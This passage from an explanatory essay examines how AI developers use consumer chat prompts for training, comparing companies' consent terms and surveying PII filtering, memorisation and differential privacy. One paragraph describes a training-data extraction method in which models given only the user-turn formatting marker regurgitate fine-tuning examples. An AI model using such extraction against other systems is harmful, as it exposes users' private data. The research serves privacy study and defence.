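Jin and colleagues roughly measured the variety of requests in three datasets by sampling 500 from each and calculating how different they were from one another on average. WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.751 for conversations written by Anthropic's crowdworkers and 0.848 for HelpSteer2. This supports the idea that users ask for a wider range of things than crowdworkers think of. But attempts to break the model's rules also add variety, and a wider range of prompts doesn't necessarily train a better assistant.

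A developer can use people's requests without relying on their ratings. It could take the tenant's request from the log and have a labeler judge the replies, as OpenAI did with user requests for InstructGPT. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the best WildBench scores came from training on random user requests with new replies from a stronger model, without using any feedback.

However, none of these experiments isolates the value of users' prompts. Jin and colleagues trained their main comparison models on WildChat requests too, so the comparisons test the feedback and the reward. Yu and colleagues came closer by comparing Chatbot Arena prompts with FLAN's. But labelers with a good brief might have written much better prompts than FLAN's, so a fair test would have to include prompts from such labelers.

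## What do users agree to when their prompts are used for training?

A user of a consumer chatbot usually agrees to training by leaving a default setting on. Developers normally exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in. If the tenant had used a housing charity's business account to write to her landlord, her request would have had more protection, even with the same name and address in it.

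### The terms for personal accounts

The table compares six companies' terms for personal accounts. The main sources are OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and help pages from Microsoft and xAI (2025). The Meta row relies on a Stanford study by King and colleagues, which used policies from May 2025.

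| Company | Training on chats | Retention | Human review | Rated chats, if the user has refused training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default; users can opt out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Staff and contractors, partly to improve models | Whole conversation may enter training |
| Anthropic | Users choose at sign-up | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; up to 30 days after deletion | Not specified for training | Whole conversation may enter training |
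| Google | On by default; users can turn off "Keep Activity" | 18 months by default; 72 hours with Keep Activity off | Yes, partly to improve models | Feedback and the last 24 hours of chats may enter training |
| Meta | On by default; no clear opt-out | As long as Meta needs them | Contractors | Not specified |
| Microsoft | On by default; users can opt out | 18 months | "Rare", for purposes such as debugging | Not specified |
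| xAI | Users can opt out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Staff, partly to improve models | Feedback may enter training |

When a user gives feedback on a Gemini response, Google may collect more than the chat she rated, even if she has turned off Keep Activity, the setting for saving chats and training on them. Google takes the last 24 hours of her chats, including uploads, as context for the feedback. If she asks Gemini about a letter from her doctor in the morning and marks an email it drafted as too blunt in the evening, Google may collect the letter too. Trained reviewers look at feedback of this kind, and Google keeps what they review for up to three years.

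The opt-outs also differ in what they cover and which features users lose. Gemini users who refuse training by turning off Keep Activity also stop new chats from being saved to their history and disconnect Gemini from Google Workspace. ChatGPT users can refuse and keep their history. But OpenAI has separate controls for voice chats and for the wider contents of coding environments in Codex. It may also train on sessions in Daybreak Blue, a programme for more sensitive work, even if the user has turned off training in the main setting. Microsoft's opt-out doesn't cover other product improvements or advertising. In some regions outside the EU and UK, people who use xAI's chatbot, Grok, without logging in can't opt out at all.

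OpenAI tells users that authorized staff and contractors may read their chats to improve its models unless they have opted out. Google says it disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them. This helps hide whose chats they are, but deleting a chat later doesn't delete the reviewed copy, because that copy is no longer linked to the account.

Microsoft has given conflicting accounts of its default. In a March article, Microsoft (2026) said that Copilot doesn't use people's prompts, files or chat history to train its "foundational models" unless they opt in. But in December 2025 Microsoft had told users they could opt *out*, and its current instructions explain where to find the switch. Both statements might be true if "foundational models" excludes some of the models behind Copilot, but few readers would guess that. The instructions are the better guide to the default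 because users have to rely on them to opt out.

Terms also change without any action by users. King and colleagues found in 2025 that Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training. By August 2026, Microsoft was applying the user's choice about training to files as well as to the rest of the conversation.

Meta gives users the least control of the six. AARP, an American organization for older people, reports that users can delete the AI's copy of a conversation by typing "/reset-ai" in the chat, but can't opt out of Meta training on their public Facebook and Instagram posts.

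### Business accounts, and discounts for data

King and colleagues studied only consumer chatbots, so their findings on Meta don't extend to its business customers. The other five companies exclude business data from training by default, with one large exception at Google.

| Service | Training | Retention, review and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI business accounts and API | Off; an organization can opt in | OpenAI receives ratings from its API test page only if the organization enables sharing |
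| Anthropic business accounts and API | Off; a customer can allow it | API data for up to 30 days in most cases; rated chats for 5 years, with possible use in training |
| Google Gemini API, paid | Off | Temporary storage |
| Google Gemini API, free | On, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK | People may read prompts and replies |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Off | Automated monitoring for abuse, without human review |
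| xAI API | Off without explicit permission | 30 days; staff may investigate misuse |

The details for Anthropic come from the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* and from *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Microsoft describes its monitoring in its guidance for business customers. xAI, which now operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, sets out its API terms in *Security*.

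Some developers offer free or discounted usage in exchange for permission to train on customers' data. OpenAI gives eligible organizations free tokens on the traffic they share, according to its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*. The daily limit is 1 million tokens on its larger models and 10 million on its smaller ones, or a quarter of that for customers on the lower usage tiers. Organizations that share evaluation data can run up to seven evaluations a week for free, and those that share data from reinforcement fine-tuning pay less to use the resulting models. If tokens cost $3 per million, a customer who used the full 1 million every day would save about $1,100 a year.

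Google makes a similar trade without a separate opt-in. Under its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), Google uses prompts from the free version of the API to improve its products, but not prompts from the paid version. The paid terms also cover free use by customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, so Google can evidently provide some free use without taking the data. According to SpaceXSI's *Enterprise FAQs*, the company sometimes offers free credits in return for permission to train on business data.

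In these deals, the organization gives consent, not the people who type the prompts. Only the organization's owner can turn on data sharing with OpenAI, and by sharing, the organization confirms that it has the necessary permissions. Suppose a letting agency runs a repairs chatbot on OpenAI's API and agrees to share data in exchange for free tokens. A tenant's messages could then train OpenAI's models even if she has never opened an account with OpenAI. OpenAI avoided this when it built InstructGPT by leaving out traffic from applications like this chatbot.

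Customers also have to trust what a developer says about the data its software sends. In July 2026, a security researcher found that Grok Build, xAI's coding assistant, was uploading entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes, about 26,000 times as much, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). The company promised to delete everything, but Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could check that it had. The company now asks Grok Build users for permission to retain data to improve the product and model.

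Even a negotiated agreement may not prevent a provider from changing how it handles customer data. Axios also reports that Anthropic began keeping data from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 30 days to support its safety work, despite having zero-retention agreements with several business customers. The change affected storage rather than training, but those customers had specifically negotiated storage terms.

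### What the Stanford study found

King and colleagues looked for the information a careful user could find. They started from each company's main privacy policy, followed the links, and then opened an account with each chatbot to collect any other documents it linked to. This produced 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers coded them by hand, using categories drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, such as what data a company collects, why, and how long it keeps the data. They added categories for practices that privacy law doesn't describe, including training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

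The study's main finding was that all six companies appeared to train on chats by default, but this is less certain for Amazon. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, where the company tells users that it may review and retain their interactions to improve services "including AI models". The study's summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". The table also lists an opt-out for Google, while the text says that neither Google nor Meta has a clear one. Google's current notice does explain how users can refuse to have their chats used for training.

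Even a team of researchers found the policies hard to piece together. They needed six documents for OpenAI alone, and nearly every company disclosed some practices in secondary pages but not in its main policy. Most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary pages, so a user who reads every email could still miss a change to the training terms.

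The companies differed most in how they treated teenagers. Anthropic bars users under 18, though it didn't verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft allowed minors but didn't train on chats from those who had logged in. Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from the age of 13 and didn't describe treating teenagers differently, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. OpenAI has since given parents a setting to control training on chats from teenagers' accounts linked to their own.

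The study covers what companies disclose, which may not match what they do. For example, only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and addresses from chats before training, but the researchers acknowledge that others may have done the same without mentioning it.

### Anthropic's change in 2025

Until September 2025, Anthropic's policy was to train on consumer chats only if the user had explicitly opted in. That August, it announced new terms for its Free, Pro and Max plans, including when people on those plans use its coding tool, Claude Code. The terms didn't apply to business accounts or the API.

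Anthropic presented this as "giving users the choice" to help improve its models. New users would choose when they signed up, and existing users would see a pop-up that they could dismiss for a few weeks. After the deadline, existing users had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Early press reports gave the deadline as September 28. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) records that the company later moved the effective date to October 8.

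Journalists described the same change as an opt-out. Heise online used the term in its headline, *Opt-out required* (2025), and Loizos (2025) wrote in *Anthropic users face a new choice* that Anthropic would keep data for five years "for those who don't opt out". All Things How, a technical how-to site, reported that the training switch in the pop-up was already on and advised readers to check it before clicking "Accept".

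Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic required users to answer, which is more than changing a default and sending an email. But if the switch started on, anyone who clicked "Accept" without reading agreed to training. For those people it worked as an opt-out, and King and colleagues classify it as one. Anthropic could have required an answer without preselecting either option.

The new terms applied only to new or resumed chats, so an old conversation stayed out of training unless the user went back to it. They also greatly extended the retention period, to five years. According to heise online, Anthropic justified this by the length of its development cycles, since a model released today began development 18 to 24 months ago. Five years covers at least two such cycles.

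Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* now gives several periods, depending on what happens to a chat:

| What happens to the chat | How long Anthropic may keep it |
|---|---|
| The user deletes it | Up to 30 days in storage |
| The user allows training | Up to 5 years, without identifying details |
| The user rates a reply | 5 years |
| Automated systems flag it as breaking the rules | Up to 2 years, and up to 7 years for the safety scores |

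Anthropic has changed how long it keeps rated chats, which has caused confusion. According to its *How long do you store personal data?*, the company kept feedback for ten years in 2024. It cut this to five in September 2025. The five-year period applies whether or not the user allows training, so someone who has refused can still cause a whole conversation to be stored for five years by pressing thumbs-down.

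Anthropic announced that users who refused training would keep the "existing 30-day data retention period". According to its help page, 30 days is how long the company takes to remove a chat from storage after the user deletes it. Anthropic may therefore keep chats that a user hasn't deleted for more than 30 days, even if the user refused training.

### Datasets built on explicit agreement

Academic researchers have been clearer about what users give in exchange for access. WildChat gave visitors to its website free access to ChatGPT models after they agreed to have their conversations collected. LMSYS-Chat-1M drew on Chatbot Arena and an earlier demonstration site, where people accepted terms of use that allowed the researchers to release what they typed.

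WildChat's users were more likely to understand what they were agreeing to than most ChatGPT users are. The site existed to collect conversations, and anyone who objected could leave before typing anything. Users could also protect themselves by asking their more sensitive questions elsewhere. The agreement for LMSYS-Chat-1M was closer to ordinary commercial terms, since people came to compare chatbots and accepted the conditions when they entered the site.

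In one respect, both groups gave up more than a commercial user does. The researchers published the conversations, so other people could download and keep copies. A developer can stop using a chat it hasn't shared.

Donation lets people decide whether to share their chats after they have written them. In the 2026 InVivoGPT study, 300 participants donated chats for research. Someone who donates a saved history can read it first, and may notice a landlord's address that she had forgotten typing. ChatGPT users can already export their data, so researchers can collect donations without special access from OpenAI. However, donation is harder to scale because fewer people are likely to go to this trouble, and those who do may be quite unlike those who don't.

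### What would count as consent?

The tenant's agreement would carry moral weight only if it were informed, specific and revocable. Whether the law accepts a default without such consent is a separate question.

To give *informed* consent, the tenant would need to know that people may read the chat, how long the company will keep it, and that a rating can override her refusal. Nobody can tell her the exact risk because, as King and colleagues point out, it is practically impossible to isolate the effect of one piece of training data. But patients agree to operations without knowing exactly what will happen, and she could also make a reasonable decision if she knew the main facts.

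Many users probably don't know the terms they agree to. King and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely read privacy policies and often misunderstand them, and that reading every policy they encounter would take hundreds of hours. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. All the participants saw the terms of service, but 98 percent missed the clauses the researchers had planted, including one that gave the company the user's first-born child as payment.

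A short pop-up takes less effort to read than full terms of service, but its design can still determine whether people agree. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy* (2002), Eric Johnson, Steven Bellman and Gerald Lohse asked people who had filled in an online survey whether they would accept invitations to more surveys about health. 48 percent agreed when they had to tick a box to join, while 96 percent ended up on the list when they had to tick a box to stay out. So about half of the people who "agreed" by not opting out would probably not have opted in if asked.

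Neither experiment involved chatbots. More users might change a chatbot's training setting, because a conversation about an illness matters more to most people than an invitation to a survey. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that everyone who leaves training on approves of it. WildChat is better evidence of what users would accept, because it shows that many people will share chats in return for free access when asked directly.

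*Specific* consent would let the tenant allow training on the boiler email but not on a conversation about her health. A single account setting can't do this. Temporary chats come closer, but she has to choose one before she knows where the conversation will lead. Consent should also be limited to a particular use. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared with other people, until a public backlash led it to remove the feature. Many of those users presumably hadn't expected strangers to find their conversations through a search.

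*Revocable* consent is the hardest to provide. Anthropic says that if users turn training off, it won't use their new or previously stored chats in future training. OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI promise this only for new conversations. No company in the table offers to remove a chat from a model it has already trained, and Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* tells users that their data will remain in such models.

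With fairly ordinary design, a developer could have a much stronger basis for saying that users had agreed. After a conversation ends, it could ask a random sample of users whether it may train on that chat, show them the text with names and addresses highlighted, and leave both answers unselected. It could then wait a month before using the chat, to give them time to change their minds. The developer would get less data and would have to interrupt people to get it.

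### The people named in the prompt

None of this would help Daniel Marsh. The tenant can't consent on his behalf, and no company has a practical way to ask him.

Developers mostly handle other people's data in prompts by giving users instructions. Anthropic encourages people not to process personal data with its products. Google tells users to get permission before recording others in a live chat, and OpenAI requires organizations that share API data to have the appropriate permissions. Such instructions can be impractical for everyday tasks. A tenant who wants help writing an email about a boiler would have to leave out any information about the recipient, or first ask him whether he minds a chatbot company training on the email.

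It would be unreasonable to require consent every time someone mentions another person. The tenant could describe her landlord to a friend or a housing adviser without asking him, and she should be able to get the same help from a chatbot. But Marsh's interest is in where the information goes next. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum uses the term *contextual integrity* for the principle that information should move in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. A housing adviser may need the landlord's name to write a letter, but wouldn't normally pass the case file to a company that trains other advisers.

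So requiring developers to remove personal details before training would better protect people like Marsh. With an invented name and address, the demonstration would teach a model just as much about writing polite emails. King and colleagues recommend that developers filter personal information out of chats by default, whatever the user has agreed to.

### The argument from privacy

People tell chatbots things that they wouldn't type into a search engine, and they give more context. King and colleagues give the example of someone's HIV status, which is sensitive in itself, but a conversation about it may also reveal how the person became infected. On this argument, users reasonably expect such a conversation to stay between them and the service, and training on it breaks that expectation even if nothing leaks.

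A company can reply that it has told users what to expect. OpenAI and Google warn people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Some developers also try to remove personal details, and a single chat usually changes a model only slightly, so the typical user may suffer no harm.

The warning is less convincing because it doesn't fit how people use the product. OpenAI noticed that many people had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and someone can't get advice about a marriage without describing it. Removing an account name doesn't always hide the person's identity, either. According to King and colleagues, contractors working on Meta's AI told reporters that they routinely saw identifying information in chats, and the reporters identified at least one user from the material. This evidence covers only one company, but it shows that users can lose privacy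 before a model is trained on their chats.

### The argument from unpaid contribution

Developers pay labelers to write prompts, but users provide theirs without pay. At $50 an hour, a labeler who spent six minutes inventing a request from a tenant with a broken boiler would earn $5 for the kind of prompt a real tenant provides for free.

But a labeler gives up time to do the work, while the tenant wanted an email anyway. Her individual contribution is also worth very little to the developer. OpenAI's offer to API customers provides a rough price, since they get one free token for each token they share, up to the limit. If her request and the reply came to 500 tokens, at $3 per million they would earn her

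$$500 \times \frac{\$3}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$0.0015$$

A thousand exchanges like this one would earn $1.50. Someone who uses an expensive service for free may well think that a fair trade.

The argument that users provide data in exchange for a free service is weaker for subscribers, who already pay. OpenAI turns training on by default for its Plus and Pro subscribers as well as its free users, and Anthropic gives its Pro and Max subscribers the same choice. Each person's chats are worth almost nothing, but the developer gains from having millions of them. Paying each person would make little sense on these figures, but a lower subscription price for people who opt in would treat them more like the businesses that get free tokens.

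### The argument from shared benefit

Microsoft's *Transparency and Control in Consumer Data Use* (2024) argues that training on real conversations gives the company's models a broader range of examples, including colloquial phrases and local references. Anthropic says users' chats also help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations. On this view, everyone should help because everyone gets a better assistant, and people who opt out benefit from the chats of those who don't.

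King and colleagues object that companies describe the benefits and leave out the risks. They single out the label on OpenAI's switch, "Improve the model for everyone", as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. Microsoft's list of benefits included using its advertising categories to learn what interests consumers, which helps Microsoft at least as much as it helps consumers. A benefit to the public is a reason to ask people for their data, but it doesn't show that they agreed.

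The best argument for a default is that developers who trained only on chats from people who had opted in would learn mostly from enthusiasts, and might serve everyone else worse. People who speak less common languages or rarely explore their settings could be missing from the data. The random invitations described above would reduce this bias, particularly if the developer offered something in return. The default doesn't produce a representative sample either, because it leaves out everyone who objects and nearly all business customers.

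Critics disagree about how far users' rights should go. In *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts that AI tools generally improve with more data and says that people should always be able to opt out. King and colleagues want lawmakers to require an opt-in. The evidence on defaults favours an opt-in if the setting is meant to reflect what users think.

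The treatment of business customers is also hard to reconcile with the argument from shared benefit. Law firms and banks use models that consumers' chats helped improve, but developers don't train on these firms' data unless the firms opt in. Developers have good reason to exempt businesses, which hold trade secrets and owe their clients confidentiality. But consumers also tell chatbots other people's secrets, and they have no legal department to negotiate for them.

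## Can private information be kept out of the trained model?

A consumer's chat may mention an illness, a password or a landlord's address. Developers can try to remove such details before training, limit how much a model learns from any one person's data, or remove the details from the model afterwards. None of these methods protects private information completely, and the best-documented leak of training data from ChatGPT users didn't involve memorization by a model.

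### What people disclose

In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) made an early count of what people reveal to chatbots. They sampled 5,000 English conversations from the million in WildChat, with at most one from each IP address, and checked them with a commercial Microsoft tool that detects personally identifiable information (PII). The tool flagged PII in more than 70 percent of the conversations, even though WildChat's creators had already used an automatic tool to remove it.

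Many of the flagged details were harmless. Most were names of people and organizations, and the detector couldn't distinguish real people from characters in stories. It also wrongly labeled pieces of code as web addresses. None of the strings it labeled as international bank account numbers was one, but most were access tokens for online services, which can be just as sensitive. Far fewer than 70 percent of the chats would therefore have exposed anyone. After human checking, Yu and colleagues counted about one sensitive piece of text for every twelve Chatbot Arena prompts.

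The PII detector also missed sensitive content that wasn't PII. Mireshghallah and colleagues used GPT-4 to label topics and found this kind of content, such as sexual preferences or drug use, in almost 15 percent of the conversations. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, which a PII detector wouldn't flag because the message names nobody.

People also disclosed personal details in tasks that don't sound personal. The detector flagged PII in 48 percent of translation requests and 16 percent of code-editing requests. People asking for help with messages often included private emails word for word, much as the tenant included her landlord's name and address.

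WildChat offered free access without an account, which may have attracted people with unusually sensitive requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a larger study of ChatGPT itself by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, classified only 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. But ChatGPT's users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day by then, so that share is roughly 48 million of them.

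### Removing identifiers

WildChat used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that relies on rules and often misses details in an unexpected format. Newer tools use language models. Privacy Filter (OpenAI, 2026), released in April 2026, is a small model that reads a text in one pass and marks each token as ordinary or as part of one of eight kinds of identifier, including names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords. Software can then replace a marked name, such as "Daniel Marsh", with a placeholder. OpenAI says it uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

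*Recall* is the share of identifiers in a text that a filter catches, and *precision* is the share of its catches that are identifiers. Privacy Filter had 98 percent recall and 94 percent precision on PII-Masking-300k, a benchmark of synthetic text.

Even a small miss rate leaves a lot behind at the scale of a chatbot. If 10 percent of a million chats contain an identifier and a filter catches 95 percent of those, the number that get through is

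$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.10 \times 0.05 = 5{,}000$$

Chats with several identifiers are harder to clean. A filter that catches each identifier 98 percent of the time would still miss at least one in about 10 percent of chats that contain five ($1 - 0.98^5$), assuming its errors are independent.

Real messages may also be harder than the benchmark. OpenAI tested the filter on short synthetic examples, some with a clue to what the identifier was, such as "This is my home landline number", and some without. Its recall was as follows:

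| Identifier | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Passwords and keys | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| All eight kinds | 86% | 71% | 58% |

Based on these figures, the filter would almost certainly catch "Daniel Marsh" but could easily leave "14 Mill Lane" in the tenant's message. Recall was only 67 percent for people's numbers written as words, such as "two six eight". OpenAI warns that the filter doesn't guarantee anonymity and recommends human review for sensitive fields such as medicine and law.

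*Outside* tests were mixed. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026) covers 32 datasets in 14 languages and uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The filter scored 0.86 on general synthetic PII, 0.60 on customer-support text and 0.46 on medical and legal questions, and did much worse on non-Latin scripts. The 0.46 understates how well the filter works, because the medical and legal dataset counts only the details of the person asking the question. Removing Marsh's name from a tenant's legal question would count as a mistake. In OpenAI's own test on that dataset, the filter caught 80 percent of the labeled details, but its precision was only 41 percent. Fine-tuning on a tenth of the dataset's training examples raised its F1 score from 0.55 to 0.96. A developer with good examples of what to remove could therefore get much better results by adapting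 the filter to its own chats.

### When the names are gone

Suppose the filter catches the name and the address, but the tenant has also written that her landlord runs the bakery downstairs and sits on the town council. She adds that the boiler broke the day after she came home with her new baby. None of these details fits the filter's eight categories. In a town with 400 landlords, perhaps three run a bakery and four sit on the council, but probably only one does both, so those two details could identify him. The landlord, Marsh, would also recognise his tenant from the baby and the boiler.

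A stricter filter could also remove jobs, dates and family events, but people disagree about which of these are private. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phone number, which is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record. The researchers labeled 200 documents by hand, separating details that should always be removed from those that depend on context, and then asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. Participants agreed with 89.4 percent of the labels for details that should always be removed, but only 47.7 percent of the labels for details that depend on context.

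The researchers scored 35 models on how well they removed the first group without damaging the surrounding text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 out of 1, while the leading general-purpose models averaged 0.71. On the 48 documents that people had also redacted, those models averaged 0.81 and the people averaged 0.77. Human reviewers would therefore not solve the problem, at least if the researchers' own labels are a fair standard.

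Removing context also makes some data less useful. The landlord email is just as useful for training if the bakery is changed to a bookshop. But the answer to whether two medicines are safe together depends on which medicines they are, and perhaps on the patient's age and illness. Replacing those facts could make the answer wrong.

### Can a model repeat what it learned?

Researchers call it *memorisation* when a model can reproduce specific text from its training data. Suppose the tenant's chat gets through the filter and the developer trains on the reply, which begins "Dear Mr Marsh" and mentions 14 Mill Lane. Another user who asks for a letter to a landlord called Marsh might then get the real address.

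Yu and colleagues found that language models they had fine-tuned on users' prompts in the ordinary way could memorise and leak some of those prompts. A 2025 paper by Federico Barbero and colleagues, *Extracting Alignment Data in Open Models*, found similar leakage in openly available models. When the researchers gave a model only the formatting marker that comes before a user's message, it often continued with text very close to the examples used in its fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

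How often a model reproduces its training data depends on what counts as a copy. Barbero and colleagues estimated that comparing the text character by character would have missed at least nine-tenths of the matches they found by comparing meaning. The broader measure suits a developer worried about competitors copying its dataset, since a maths problem is still recognisable with one number changed. It overstates the privacy risk, however, because the same change to an address means it no longer shows where Marsh lives.

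Memorisation also depends on the rest of the training data. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (2025), Jaydeep Borkar and colleagues found that adding some people's details could make a model memorise up to 7.5 times as many details about others. Later training on similar-looking details could also make a model start reproducing details from earlier in its training. This effect accounted for up to a third of the memorisation in their experiments. A developer that tests a model once and then keeps training it could miss the details that emerge later.

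The researchers in these experiments had the models' training data. Outsiders can't measure the rate for ChatGPT or Claude in the same way, because they can't recognise a leaked chat without a copy of it. The developers could measure it by adding a thousand invented addresses to the training data and checking how many the finished model can complete.

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that memorisation gets too much attention. They reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from 2016 to 2025 and found that 92 percent dealt with memorisation or with cryptographic protection for chats. Less than 8 percent covered the other dangers they identify, such as agents passing on private data or models working out someone's location from a photo. They also point to the risks of storing chats. For example, public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's Grok. In May 2025,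 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats even if users had deleted them, and this obligation ended that September.

Counting papers measures researchers' interest rather than harm, and memorisation might have caused more trouble if fewer people had studied it. But the stored chat seems a greater risk to the tenant than the trained model, because someone who gets into the log can read her whole conversation. Someone questioning the model may get only a fragment, or an invented address that looks as convincing as a real one.

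### Limiting what one record can change

Filters try to find the private parts of a text. *Differential privacy* limits the influence of the whole record, so nobody has to decide which parts are private. It compares two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. For a training process $M$ and any set of possible results $S$, it requires

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

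and the same with $D$ and $D'$ swapped. If a record is everything that one person contributed, her data can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance, $\delta$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

Suppose a model trained without the landlord email would have a one-in-a-million chance of giving Marsh's address in answer to some question. Ignoring $\delta$, training on the email could raise that chance to at most

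- 1.1 in a million if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1
- about 1 in 2,500 if $\varepsilon$ is 5.98, the weaker of two settings that Yu and colleagues tested
- certainty if $\varepsilon$ is 20, since $e^{20}$ is about 485 million

These are upper limits, and the real increase may be much smaller. The models that Yu and colleagues trained with differential privacy did not leak the prompts that the ordinary models had memorised.

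To get such a guarantee, a developer uses differentially private training. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's parameters, and an unusual example may change them a lot. In differentially private training, the developer caps the size of each example's change, adds the changes together and then adds random noise. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of emails, such as a polite opening, but the noise mostly hides an address that appears in only one.

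### Protecting a person instead of a prompt

Yu and colleagues' guarantee covers one prompt, but people send many. If each prompt has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the guarantee for someone with 200 prompts can weaken to

$$200 \times 0.1 = 20$$

OpenAI limited InstructGPT's data to 200 prompts per user ID, so a single user could contribute 200 prompts about the same dispute. The model would then have 200 chances to learn her landlord's name, and protecting each prompt separately could leave her with no meaningful privacy guarantee.

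The allowance $\delta$ grows as well. For $k$ prompts, the general bound is

$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

Yu and colleagues used a $\delta$ of one in two million with an $\varepsilon$ of 5.98. For a person with three prompts, $\delta_k$ is about 0.08. With four it is about 31, and because a probability can't exceed 1, the formula then gives no guarantee. A closer analysis of a particular training run may give a better bound, but we can still conclude little about regular users' privacy from a guarantee that covers only single prompts.

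A developer can fix this by treating all of a user's prompts as one record and capping their combined influence on the model. It can also limit how many prompts it uses from each person. If each prompt has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, a limit of ten prompts would give each user an $\varepsilon$ of 1, which allows a change by a factor of at most 2.7. Both measures reduce what the developer can learn from its heaviest users.

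Even this wouldn't fully protect Marsh. If a dozen of his tenants complain about him to the same chatbot, his name is in a dozen users' records, and a guarantee that covers each user separately doesn't hide information that appears in all their records.

### Synthetic prompts and their cost

Differential privacy in training does not protect users' prompts from the labelers who read them beforehand. Yu and colleagues' synthetic prompts address this, because labelers could answer or rank them without seeing what any user had typed. The model that generated them was trained on the real prompts with differential privacy. The synthetic prompts keep that privacy guarantee, because nothing a developer does with them can reveal more about the real prompts than the generator itself does.

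The first batch of a million imitations didn't have quite the same mix of topics as the real prompts. To correct this, the researchers sorted the imitations into 1,000 clusters, matched each of the 180,000 real prompts to the nearest cluster, and added random noise to the number of real prompts in each cluster. They then picked imitations from the clusters in proportion to these noisy counts. The counts stayed useful because a cluster had 180 real prompts on average and the noise was typically around 10. This step raised the overall $\varepsilon$ only from 5.94 to 5.98.

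The table shows how often a judge model preferred each 7-billion-parameter model to one trained on FLAN prompts.

| Training data | $\varepsilon$ | Win rate against FLAN |
|---|---|---|
| Real prompts | No guarantee | 68.9% |
| Synthetic prompts, matched to the real topics | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic prompts, matched to the real topics | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic prompts, not matched | 5.94 | 62.7% |
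| Real prompts and answers, with private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |

With the synthetic method, privacy protection lowered the model's score by 1.1 points at the weaker setting and 3.3 at the stronger one. Training privately on the real conversations lowered it by 8.2 points, perhaps because answers are much longer than prompts and harder to protect. So the synthetic method gave a better model and also kept users' words away from labelers.

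A guarantee that covered all of a user's data would reduce the model's quality more. Imitating the data can't preserve everything, because the noise that hides one person's address also hides any request that only a few people make. A win rate averaged over 800 prompts wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at rare tasks.

In 2025, Google took a more demanding approach with VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model trained under differential privacy from the start. Google detected no memorisation, but judged the model about as capable as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee ($\varepsilon = 2$) applied to passages of 1,024 tokens rather than to people. The loss of a point or two from using synthetic prompts looks small next to VaultGemma's loss of capability, though Yu and colleagues' generator started from a model that Meta had pretrained without differential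 privacy.

### Why deletion rarely reaches a finished model

Suppose the tenant deletes her chat six months later. The developer can erase the log, but by then it may have sent the prompt to a vendor, trained on the resulting demonstration and used the comparison to train a reward model. It may also have used the finished assistant to write synthetic data for the next one. Training on her email and millions of other examples made tiny changes to a vast number of parameters, so the model contains no separate copy to delete. This is why companies' promises about withdrawal cover only future training.

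Companies can still block private information from a model's outputs. OpenAI lets people ask it to remove verifiable personal data from its models' outputs and trains the models to decline some requests for private information. That could help Marsh, who has no chat to delete. But he would need to know that the model could produce his address before he could ask for its removal, and blocking an answer doesn't remove what the model learned.

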